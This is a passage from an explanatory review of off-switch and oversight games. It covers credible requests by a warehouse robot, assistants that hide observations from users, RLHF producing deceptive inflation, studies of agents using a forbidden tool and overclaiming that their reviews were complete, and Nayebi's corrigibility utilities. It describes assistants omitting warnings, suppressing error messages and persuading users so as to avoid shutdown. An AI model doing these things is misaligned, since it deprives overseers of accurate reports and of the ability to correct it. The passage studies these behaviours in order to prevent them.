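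Suppose the operator has the values in the table and, like the assistant-unaware human, uses only what she knew before the request. She expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she trusts the robot. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't make a request that would cost 100 and change nothing. If the rack is damaged, the robot goes ahead even though it knows that the expected loss to an operator with these values is 840.

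Now suppose the robot asks only when it has found damage, and the operator knows this. She can then infer from a request that the retrieval is worth −840 to her, so she stops it. Such a request is credible, meaning that the human rightly treats it as evidence about what the assistant has seen. The table compares this arrangement with three others, averaged over both states of the rack and both kinds of operator.

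| Robot's policy | Operator's response to a request | Gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | Goes by her prior belief | −100 |
| Asks only about damaged racks | Goes by her prior belief | −30 |
| Never asks | None needed | 0 |
| Asks only about damaged racks | Treats it as a warning | +96 |

The robot that asks every time does worst, because the operator learns nothing from its requests and approves them all. Even if requests were free, asking every time would gain 0, while asking only about damaged racks would gain 0.3 × 0.5 × 840 = 126.

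The cost can make a request easier to interpret. If the rack is sound, no reply from the operator could make up for the 100 lost by asking, so a robot that shares her payoff has no reason to ask. Only a robot that has found damage could gain from it. An operator who works this out can treat even an unexpected request as a warning, even if she and the robot never agreed on what a request would mean. A free request is weaker evidence, because a robot with a sound rack would lose nothing by sending one to an operator who approves everything.

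### The two thresholds

Whether the harm occurs depends on b, the chance that the operator's values would lead her to stop a harmful retrieval, and q, the chance that the rack is damaged.

The value of b determines whether a credible request is worth its cost. A robot that has found damage pays c_ask for certain. With probability b, the operator stops the retrieval, which saves 840 minus any cost of overseeing, c_ov. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

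b > b* = c_ask / (840 − c_ov) = 100/840 ≈ 0.12

The prior probability of damage, q, doesn't appear in this formula. The robot asks only after finding damage, and by then it no longer matters how likely damage was beforehand. A low q lowers the average gain, because the robot finds damage less often, but it doesn't affect whether the robot should ask when it does.

The value of q matters only to an operator who ignores what requests reveal. She will stop the retrieval only if its average value to her is below −c_ov, which happens when

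q > q* = (430 + c_ov) / (430 + 840) = 430/1,270 ≈ 0.34

If q is above q*, she is suspicious enough to stop any retrieval the robot asks about. Because the robot asks only about damaged racks, the pair then earns as much as it would with credible requests. If q is at or below q*, she never steps in and the robot never asks. The region of avoidable harm is therefore b > b* and q ≤ q*. Tong calls q* "the price of non-credible communication", because it limits the pair only when the human doesn't treat a request as a warning.

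Inside the region, the average loss from ignoring requests is q(840b − 100), or 96 in the example. The loss grows with q until the operator becomes worried enough to step in, then drops to zero. A slightly pessimistic operator would therefore do better than an accurate one. If she believed that 35% of racks were damaged when the true share was 30%, she would correctly stop every retrieval the robot asked about.

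As in the Oversight Game, Tong's operator decides whether to oversee before she learns whether the robot has asked. Her choice matters only if the robot has asked, so she should decide as if it had, just as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction should bid as if she had won.

### One human type and the original game

Tong states that the model reduces to the 2017 off-switch game if it has one round, one human type, and an overseer who can only approve the action or stop it. This appears to be a slip. A human type in the model is a set of values, so with only one type, the assistant knows what the human wants. It also knows whether its proposal is harmful, so it can calculate the action's value exactly, but the 2017 theorem depends on the assistant being uncertain about that value.

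The correct reduction keeps many human types but only one assistant type, so the assistant has no private information about its proposal. The value of the action then depends only on the human's type, which only she knows. Requests and oversight must also be free. An assistant that asks then gets the larger of U_a and 0 in every case, as in the original game.

Overman and Bayati reproduce the moves of the 2017 game, but not its information structure, by adding a human who always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the system down. They acknowledge that the assistant's reason to ask then comes from the rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what the human wants.

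In Tong's model, unlike in the original game, the assistant can play or ask but can't switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant had no reason to switch itself off, but the warehouse robot often would have one. Let v be the value of a retrieval from a damaged rack to the kind of operator who wouldn't stop it. Tong requires only that v is not negative. With b = 0.5, going ahead is worth (v − 840)/2 to a robot that has found damage, cancelling is worth 0, and a credible request is worth v/2 − 100. If v is below 200, the robot does best to cancel the retrieval without asking.

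A robot that could cancel would go ahead only if v were above 840, even with an operator who ignores what requests reveal. Between 200 and 840 it would cancel, although a credible request would have been better. In that range, ignoring requests would lead to a missed retrieval rather than a toppled stack. The avoidable harm in the example therefore arises partly because the interface gives the robot no way to drop its own proposal.

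### Learning from accidents

If the same situation comes up repeatedly, the operator's belief won't stay at 0.30. Tong studies a repeated version in which the rack's condition, damaged or sound, and the operator's values stay the same throughout, and a shutdown lasts for one round. The operator still acts on the belief she holds at the start of each round, but she updates it afterwards.

One way out of the region of avoidable harm is for her to see what happens when the robot goes ahead. Her belief is easiest to follow on the scale log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of damage. Each outcome moves her along this scale by the logarithm of its probability on a damaged rack divided by its probability on a sound one. If the rack is damaged, the average move is upwards. Write η for its size, L for the distance from her starting belief to q*, and M for the largest upward move that one outcome can cause.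 The expected number of retrievals before she passes q* then satisfies

L/η ≤ E[τ*] ≤ (L + M)/η

The average distance she has covered when she passes q* equals η times the average number of retrievals. That distance is at least L, and it is at most L + M because only the last move carries her past the threshold. If the robot never stopped retrieving, she would eventually become certain of the damage.

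The bounds apply only when the same outcomes are possible on damaged and sound racks. The warehouse example breaks this condition because a stack never topples from a sound rack, and learning there is much faster. On a damaged rack, nine retrievals in ten end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and either one proves the damage. The tenth looks normal, but that outcome is twice as likely on a damaged rack as on a sound one, so it raises her belief that the rack is damaged from 0.30 to 0.46. One retrieval from a damaged rack is therefore always enough to bring her belief above 0.34, but it usually ends in the accident that a credible request would have prevented.

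Learning is slower when harm is rare and severe. Suppose that a serious accident loses 11,000 and happens in 20% of retrievals from a damaged rack and 10% of those from a sound one, while an uneventful retrieval gains 1,700. The averages are still −840 and +430, so the two thresholds do not change. But η falls to about 0.044, and the bounds on the expected number of retrievals are now 4 and 20. At an average loss of 840 each, the operator would lose between about 3,400 and 16,500 before she was ready to step in.

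### Signalling by asking

The robot can also ask even when it knows that the operator will let the current retrieval go ahead. Tong considers a robot that asks in every round when the rack is damaged and never asks when it is sound. The operator doesn't act on a request in the round it arrives, but by the next round she is certain of the damage. With the values in the table, she stops every retrieval from then on.

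Tong compares this policy with one in which the robot goes ahead for ever and nobody steps in. The robot pays for a request in every round, but the savings start one round late, so they count for γ times as much. Given that the rack is damaged, the difference in value is

[bγ(840 − c_ov) − c_ask] / (1 − γ)

which is positive if b is above b*/γ. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13. At b = 0.5, signalling is then worth 2,780 more than going ahead for ever.

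This threshold applies to a deliberately simple policy. The robot keeps asking even after an operator who knows about the damage has let a retrieval through, which shows that she doesn't mind the damage. If the robot stopped asking then, it would bear such an operator's share of the cost for only two rounds. With γ = 0.9, signalling would then be better than going ahead in every round if b were above about 0.03.

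The two results can't be compared directly. The bounds on learning are given in rounds, with no values assigned to those rounds. The result on signalling does include values, but it compares signalling with a pair that never changes course, and an operator who watched that many retrievals would eventually become suspicious. Tong leaves open whether signalling is better than letting the operator learn from outcomes and waiting to ask until she is ready to act on a request.

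In the warehouse example, the early request isn't worthwhile. It costs 100 and prevents nothing, because the operator doesn't react until the following round, and by then one retrieval would have changed her mind anyway. With the rare, severe accidents, signalling is much more attractive, because it shortens to one round a period that would otherwise last between 4 and 20 rounds on average. An operator who reacted at once would be better still, since she could also stop the first retrieval.

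Nobody has yet worked out the best way to combine the two routes, or whether it would follow a simple threshold. Tong also assumes that the operator's values and the state of the rack are independent, which may be false if, for example, cautious operators tend to work where the equipment is old. In a single round, dependence only changes which probabilities matter. The robot should compare 0.12 with the chance that the operator would want to stop, given that the rack is damaged. An operator who ignores requests should compare 0.34 with the chance of damage, given her own values. The effect of dependence over repeated rounds has not been worked out.

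The game has no lasting physical consequences either. A stack that topples in one round is back in place for the next, so the operator suffers only the immediate loss from an accident and learns from it. Learning from outcomes therefore looks less harmful than it would be in a warehouse where someone has to clear the aisle, and much less harmful than it would be if nobody could undo the damage.

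## Assistants that can change what the human sees

In the games described so far, neither player could change what the other observed. Real assistants often control some of what the human sees, because they choose which logs to keep, which search results to show and how much of a document to summarise. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever do better by showing her less, and find three reasons it might.

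### What counts as interference

An action interferes with the human's observations if the assistant has another action that would

- have the same effect on the state of the world and on the immediate payoff, and
- give her a strictly more informative signal about the state, whatever she does herself.

As before, one signal is more informative than another if the human could turn the first into the second by adding noise, but not the reverse. The first condition excludes ordinary trade-offs, so an assistant that skips a log because writing it would delay an urgent repair is not interfering.

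In one example, an assistant installs CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −1/2 on average, so she doesn't run it and the payoff is 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff is 1/2. Leaving logging off would be interference, and the best assistant here turns it on even though the log reveals the assistant's own failures.

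Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it has no private information, that is, if the human can work out everything it has seen from her own observations. They start with an optimal policy pair and replace each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. The human knows what the assistant saw and what it would have done under the original policy, so she can add the missing noise herself and respond as she did before. The payoff therefore stays the same.

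### Hiding things to pass on information

An assistant that has private information may need to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose a user asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA she can install. Only she can see which versions are available, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove any versions from the list before she sees it. Installing a version that is available and compatible is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

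If the assistant removes nothing, she has to guess. When all combinations with at least one usable version are equally likely, her guess is right about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, every version left works and the payoff is always 1. Yet each removal is interference, because she could have produced the shorter list from the full one by crossing out the same entries. The assistant therefore interferes in every optimal policy pair. She doesn't need to decode the list either, since she can pick any version on it.

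A user who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shorter list which available versions will work, which the full list couldn't have told her. But she no longer learns which incompatible versions are available, so neither list is a noisy copy of the other. The shorter list looks less informative only to someone who doesn't know why entries are missing.

For this reason, Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world and on immediate payoffs would give a human who knows the policy a more informative signal. They prove that some optimal pair always avoids interference in this sense. Among the assistant's policies that belong to optimal pairs, at least one leaves the human least uncertain about the state on average. If this policy interfered, a more informative policy with the same effects would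 leave her less uncertain. That policy would also belong to an optimal pair, since she could ignore the extra information, but this contradicts the fact that the first policy leaves her least uncertain.

Inaction can also count as interference when whole policies are judged. If an assistant knows a door is locked, and the human would learn this by watching the assistant try the handle, then not trying the handle withholds information from her.

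A message channel also removes the need for interfering actions. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, some optimal pair has no interfering actions, and the human takes her other observations at face value. In the example, the assistant would leave the list alone and tell her which versions are compatible. This result assumes that messages are free and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds in practice, so they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

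### Hiding things to learn what the human wants

In the next example, the human has information that the assistant lacks. A user has to choose one of two computers in a cluster for a job. Each is built around either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either AMD or Intel. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. She cares a great deal about that choice and only a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant doesn't know which type of processor or which CPU maker she prefers.

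Suppose both computers on offer are CPU machines, one from each maker. Getting her preferred maker is worth 1, and getting her preferred type of machine later is worth 10. If she simply picks the computer she likes better, the assistant learns which maker she prefers but nothing about GPUs. But the assistant can alter the display so that one of the computers appears to be a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals the preference that matters later, although it gets her the right maker only by luck. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the expected payoffs are:

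| What happens | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True display, she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display, she picks her favourite | 1/2 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, her pick is a code for GPU or CPU | 1/2 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, she also states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false display still counts as interference when the whole policy is considered. Letting the assistant send messages to the human doesn't help either, because the assistant has nothing to tell her.

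The third row shows that interference is unnecessary if the human plays optimally. She and the assistant could agree that picking the first computer means "I prefer GPUs", whichever computer she wants. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because people usually choose what they want when a choice has no further effect on the world. Letting her state her preferences is a more natural fix. If she and the assistant can exchange unlimited messages, there is an optimal pair in which she chooses naturally and the assistant never interferes at either level.

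An assistant could ask the human what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues reply that they have in mind assistants with many decisions to make, where asking each time would be a burden. However, an assistant could ask once about a preference that affects many later decisions and remember the answer.

### Hiding things to prevent mistakes

The last incentive arises when the human makes mistakes, even if neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues model her mistakes with the standard Boltzmann model, in which she chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). She therefore errs more often when the options are close in value, and less often when β is higher.

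Suppose she has to run a command with one of two flags, settings that change what the command does. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which tells her which flag is right and what it is worth, or a short summary, which tells her only which flag is right. Showing the summary is interference. With β = 1, her choices are:

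| What she sees | Value of the right flag, as far as she knows | Chance she picks it | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, low stakes | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full page, high stakes | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The full page is worth 3.86 on average, less than the 3.93 from the summary. She takes slightly more care when she learns that the stakes are high, but becomes much more careless when she learns that they are low.

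The effect in this example comes entirely from the assumption that people choose less carefully when less is at stake. Page length plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long page. The summary is better only if β is above about 0.77, so hiding the stakes helps a fairly reliable human and harms a very unreliable one. As β grows further, the advantage shrinks towards zero, because a human who makes no errors earns 4 with either page.

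This incentive therefore disappears when the human plays optimally. Judging whole policies doesn't remove it, because the summary is less informative at both levels, and a message channel doesn't help when neither player has anything to report. In the earlier example, the human did worse after seeing an exact number because she ignored what the assistant's request revealed, whereas here she draws the right conclusions but makes a mistake when choosing.

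### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant both conveys and destroys information by hiding products. The human chooses one of five products. Each product's value to both players is the sum of two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant then hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the attribute she sees.

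The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second attribute, counting any it can't see as 0.5. The researchers ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting. They first let the assistant see two of the second attributes and varied β from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her no choice. As she became more reliable, hiding too many did more harm, because it took away options she could have judged well.

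They then varied how many second attributes the assistant could see. When it saw none, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff, which is consistent with the theorem about private information. The more second attributes it saw, the more products were worth hiding, up to a point.

The extreme cases of this game have exact solutions, which show the same pattern. If m products remain visible, a human who makes no errors gets m/(m + 1) on average from the attribute she sees. She also gets the average second attribute of the visible products, because her choice doesn't depend on it. The expected payoffs are:

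| Human | Second attributes the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | **1.21** |
| Makes no errors | 0 | **1.33** | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Makes no errors | 2 | 1.33 | **1.35** | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Makes no errors | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | **1.42** | **1.42** | 1.33 |

Even when the assistant sees all five second attributes, hiding four products is no better than hiding none. For a reliable human, hiding products improves the result by at most about 6% in this table. The assistant in the simulation could not send the human messages. If it could report the second attributes, a human who made no errors could pick the best product every time, and hiding products would be unnecessary.

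### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues call all this "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. She does this by accounting for the assistant's behaviour when she applies Bayes' rule to her observations. Suppose an installation fails half of the time, a success produces no message, and the assistant hides half of the error messages. If she sees no message, she should put the chance of success at 2/3, and the installation will have succeeded in two thirds of such cases. She is less certain than she would be if the assistant hid nothing, since the absence of a message would then guarantee success.

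Calibrated beliefs about which policy the assistant might have are enough; she doesn't need to know the policy exactly. If the policy changes between games, she can track it by knowing where it started and how it changes. In the cluster example, she would know that some of the GPU machines on her screen aren't real, but she would still choose by type as long as some of them are real.

This argument does not cover a user who is wrong about the policy. A user who believed that the assistant never hid errors would take silence as proof of success and be wrong a third of the time. The same goes for a user who believes a false GPU machine is real.

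### Training on what the human can see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already studied what happens when such a user's judgements train the assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. If those people see only part of what happened, training rewards whatever looks best to them.

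Let J be a policy's true average payoff and J_obs the average payoff that the human believes it earns. The difference is

J_obs − J = (average overestimate) − (average underestimate)

Suppose no policy both looks best to the human and is actually best. Training favours the policy that looks best, which has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs minus J is larger. It must therefore increase the human's overestimates, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or reduce her underestimates while lowering J, which they call overjustification. Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

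In Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, the assistant learns to suppress error messages from a failed installation, because the human rarely suspects that an empty log conceals a failure. In their example of overjustification, it tries to prove that an installation worked by producing a long log that she would rather not read. Both problems disappear if she knows the assistant's policy and can reason perfectly, since J_obs then equals J. Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for what the human believes when she sees only part of the situation. This correction produced the best policy in three of four small test cases, while standard training failed in all four. In general, though, her feedback may not contain enough information to recover what she wants.

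Later work has cast doubt on the best-known early experiment on this problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human preferences made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that most stories in the reading task were cut too short for the model to determine the answer, and that the reward model scoring its answers was never given the stories. When they fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they don't dispute that such training can reward misleading people.

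Later experiments give better evidence. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a search task and a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. The models used the tool in less than 1% of cases before training and in more than 99% after training on results alone. Adding a second model, trained to find violations in the full record of the first model's actions, reduced this to almost zero.

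Leading models also misreport their work in ordinary use. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. The models skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the skipped files. The study did not test whether training on partial feedback causes this.

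Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about an AI system's behaviour is certain to make it honest, even if the feedback is perfect. The system may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true, which match its beliefs only as long as the evaluators can tell what is true.

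## Rewards that make the assistant wait whatever it knows

When the assistant in an optimal policy pair asks less, the human still gets the highest expected payoff she can. In the file deletion game, for example, running legacy code without asking raises the payoff from 1 to 7/4. Garber and colleagues argue that it still helps to know when an assistant has a reason to avoid its off switch, whether or not avoiding it does harm. They add that the payoff function may leave out part of what the human wants, since the usual kinds of payoff function can't express some complex preferences. An assistant that maximises an incomplete function may hurt her by acting alone.

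### Errors that a veto can catch

This reply works only if the missing part of the human's preferences affects her answer. Unless she says no, waiting leads to the same outcome as acting, so it doesn't protect her.

Suppose the user's folder also holds family photos one time in ten. She can see them, but the payoff function ignores them. A program that works deletes them, a loss to her of 50. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately, it sometimes deletes the photos, and the pair's true payoff falls from 1.75 to 0.375. If it always waits, she refuses whenever she sees photos, and the pair's true payoff is 0.9. Always waiting is better whenever her loss from the photos being deleted would be more than 29.

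Suppose instead that one modern program in ten also erases her backups, which lowers the program's value by 20, and that only the assistant can tell which programs do this. On version 2.0, modern code is still worth 5 − 2 = 3 on average, so she approves it, and one time in ten she loses her backups even though the assistant asked.

Her answers also have to take into account things the payoff function leaves out, such as the photos. In the formal game, she chooses her answers to maximise the same function as the assistant, so she would ignore the photos too, and would save them only when she refused for some other reason.

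The payoff function also can't represent any value the human places on making the decision herself, because the payoff is the same whether the assistant acts alone or she approves the action. In the original file deletion game, she would be better off with an assistant that always waited if she valued making each decision at more than 3/2.

### Five utilities

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards the assistant directly for waiting, rather than relying on the payoff to give it a reason to wait. The paper's use of "corrigible" follows criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible system shuts down when asked, does not prevent or cause the pressing of its off switch, passes these properties on to any systems it creates, and otherwise pursues its task.

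Nayebi uses the partially observable off-switch game but lets the assistant send a message with its move. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. The weights in the table are one choice that works for file deletion.

| Utility | How the assistant scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | α₁ = 23 |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change it causes in the expected chance that the switch works | α₂ = 13 |
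| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything it states is true, −1 otherwise | α₃ = 12 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change it causes in a chosen set of quantities, from 0 to −1 | α₄ = 11 |
| U₅, task | The ordinary payoff, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy three further conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

In the file deletion game, every payoff is between −5 and 5, so B = 5. If c_min is −1, the right-hand sides are 22.5, 10.5 and 10, and the weights satisfy all three conditions.

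Nayebi describes c_min as the smallest negative value that the impact utility can take. This could mean the most negative value, but the proof requires the one closest to zero, because even the slightest impact has to outweigh the whole range of task payoffs. The two readings agree here if the only quantity in the set is whether the switch works, because the impact utility is then −1 for acting, which disables the switch, and 0 for waiting. If the slightest possible impact were 0.1, the weights would have to grow to something like 158, 103, 102, 101 and 1. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding small impacts up to a minimum size to keep the weights manageable.

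Under these conditions, an assistant following any optimal policy waits after every observation, leaves the switch working, makes no false statement and incurs no impact penalty (Theorem 1). Within those limits, it maximises the task payoff.

### Why waiting always scores higher

The proof that the assistant waits compares the worst possible score for waiting with the best possible score for anything else. An assistant that waits gets 23 for deference and loses nothing on switch access. At worst, it also lies (−12), has the maximum impact (−11) and loses 5 on the task, for a total of −5. An assistant that acts or switches itself off gets −23 for deference. At best, it is truthful (+12), has no impact and gains 5 on the task, for a total of −6. Waiting therefore scores higher in every case. In symbols, the guaranteed margin is

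Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

which equals 1 with these weights, and the first weight condition is exactly the requirement that Δ₁ be positive.

The comparison doesn't involve probabilities, observations or the human's answers, so an assistant with these utilities would keep waiting even when the user learns her full version number or the assistant gains an extra message. Nayebi attributes the drop in deference in such cases to the information that waiting conveys. This explanation is incomplete, since the drop also occurs with an assistant-unaware human, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

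The assistant also waits no matter how badly the human judges. With these utilities, even the self-driving car in the earlier example would let the toddler switch it off.

### The price of always waiting

If the assistant waits in silence, the file deletion pair earns 1 instead of the optimal 7/4. The loss can be much larger. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +5 or −5, the assistant knows which, and the human has seen nothing. The pair would earn 5/2 on average if the assistant were free to decide, but 0 if it waited silently.

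If the assistant can report everything it has seen, the loss disappears, and the pair in the file deletion game earns 2. Some of the loss may remain when the assistant can send only a limited set of messages. For example, in the earlier game with three kinds of code and two messages, always waiting earns 9.75 instead of 9.875.

These figures also leave out the time the human must spend answering every request. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count the need for constant supervision as a drawback of relying on shutdown instructions.

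### Whether the assistant has to tell her everything

The truthfulness utility rules out false statements but does not require the assistant to report anything. An assistant scores +1 if it sends no message or makes a true but useless remark. Its reason to report the type of code comes from the task utility, which has the lowest weight. Reporting raises the expected task payoff from 1 to 2, so the optimal assistant reports, provided that sending a message does not lower its payoff and the user responds sensibly.

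This creates a problem when the payoff function is incomplete, the case that motivated forced deference. Suppose the assistant can see that a modern program will erase the backups, which the payoff function ignores. If it reports only that the code is modern, the user approves on version 2.0, and the expected task payoff is 2.5. If it also mentions the backups, she refuses on both versions, and the task payoff is 0. Both reports are true and the assistant waits either way, but it leaves the backups out because its total is 37.5 if it omits them and 35 if it mentions them.

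Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the impact utility to deal with this. The published version says that this utility blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. It would do so here if it tracked the backups. Erasing them would then reduce the assistant's reward by more than the task could add, so the assistant would do better to warn her. But a designer who thought of tracking the backups could probably have put them in the payoff function too.

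Tracking too much causes the opposite problem. If the set included the files that the user wants to delete, the penalty for a successful deletion would also outweigh the gain, and the assistant would prefer any true message that made her refuse. The proof assumes that some truthful message always leads to zero impact, so the designer has to choose quantities that the task doesn't change.

The published version also adds a quantity that records whether the assistant's utilities and weights are unchanged. Nayebi intends this to discourage the assistant from altering them or getting a human to do so. However, if the assistant honestly reports a flaw in its utilities, a human might fix them, and the assistant would lose points for causing the change.

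### A vigilant human

Waiting protects the human only if she refuses harmful actions. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human guarantees the other. Suppose an action always loses 2 and the human approves everything. A corrigible assistant will wait, receive her approval and cause the loss. Conversely, if an action is always good, an assistant that takes it without asking benefits her but isn't corrigible.

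To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi borrows conditions from Carey and Everitt, who call an assistant "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies all three of the following:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she has seen, shutdown has a higher expected value for her than letting it continue.
- **Caution:** shutting it down has an expected value of at least zero. Otherwise the assistant could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

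They prove that such an assistant is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the human orders a shutdown and the assistant obeys. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The expected value is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which is zero or more under the caution condition. The guarantee is modest, since a human who refuses everything also counts as vigilant.

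Carey and Everitt require the assistant to ensure that the human is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that she is. This difference matters when the assistant can withhold information. If losing the backups reduced the payoff by 100 instead of 20, modern code would have an average payoff of -5 on version 2.0, and a vigilant user would refuse it. A user who trusted the assistant to mention any danger would approve it. Her mistake would violate Nayebi's assumption, so the guarantee would no longer hold, even though the assistant had waited and told no lies.

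Vigilance is also hard to build into an assistant. Whether a human is vigilant depends on her true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew that function could simply have the assistant maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training the assistant to explain the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate them. But their guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, so they expect some existing methods to be inadequate.

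In return, obedience and vigilance protect a human who changes her mind. Carey and Everitt prove that together they are equivalent to "non-obstruction", which means that if her preferences and behaviour change in a way that leaves her vigilant, she does no worse than if she had shut the assistant down. For example, if the user decides to keep her files after all, an assistant that always waits lets her refuse, while one that runs legacy code at once deletes the files if she has version 1.0.

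### Learned utilities and many rounds

A real system would have to learn these utilities from data and would pursue them imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an impact penalty by

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the margins for truthfulness and low impact, ε_ctrl is the loss from imperfect planning, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned total. With the file deletion weights, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If planning is perfect and the learned total is never off by more than 0.01, the bound is about 9%. That is a demanding standard, since the total can range from −64 to 40. The paper's abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the proof limits the error in every possible case. A learned model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations.

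When the game has many rounds, shutdown also ends the rewards for waiting. Suppose one true message would persuade the user to approve a program that loses 5 points, while a fuller one would lead her to shut the assistant down for good. Persuading her loses 5 points now but preserves the 23 points for waiting in the next round. Counting only those two amounts, the assistant should persuade her if the discount factor γ is above about 0.22.

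Nayebi rules out such trade-offs by requiring each margin to exceed the largest difference later rounds could make, which is 2B_maxγ/(1 − γ). Here B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus Bα₅, or 64 in the example, so γ would have to be below 1/129. Other weights allow a larger γ, and Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 when c_min is −1. But that calculation raises the weight on low impact without raising the three weights that must stay above it. When all the conditions are met, the limit is 1/11. Overman and Bayati used γ = 0.99 in their grid world.

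For larger values of γ, Nayebi proposes capping the reward in each round. A cap of C limits the later losses to 2Cγ/(1 − γ), but it also limits the gain from one safe move to 2C. Once γ reaches 1/2, the later losses could be at least as large as that gain, so a cap can't make the argument work.

The other results for many rounds are also weak:

- The bound on the probability of failure grows by a factor of roughly 1/γ with each extra round, so by more than 11 if γ is below 1/11.
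- The model includes a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Even if no failure occurs, the bound on the chance that the meter gets close to 1 within ten rounds is about 95%.
- The guarantee of a benefit to the human applies only if the expected task payoff in every round is at least B. Since B is also the maximum, every round would have to go perfectly, and the formula then allows no error at all.

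The guarantees also assume that nobody tampers with the utilities. Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary altered system will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. In the published version, Nayebi describes the results as a guide to what developers should measure, not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### Deference by design or by reasoning

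In the original off-switch game, the assistant waits because the human's answer is useful to it. Nayebi instead rewards deference directly, and the assistant waits because waiting earns more than anything else could. The theorem shows how large the rewards must be, and that deference, honesty and caution can be combined with a task. It doesn't explain why a helpful assistant would want oversight, because deference is already part of the reward.

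The case for stipulating deference is that derived deference weakens if the assistant is overconfident or the human is irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites a caveat from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an assistant able to get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. A large enough reward for waiting makes the assistant defer in all these cases within a single round.

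The proposal has received few published responses. Overman and Bayati mention that it satisfies criteria for corrigibility without requiring uncertainty about preferences, but they don't assess it.

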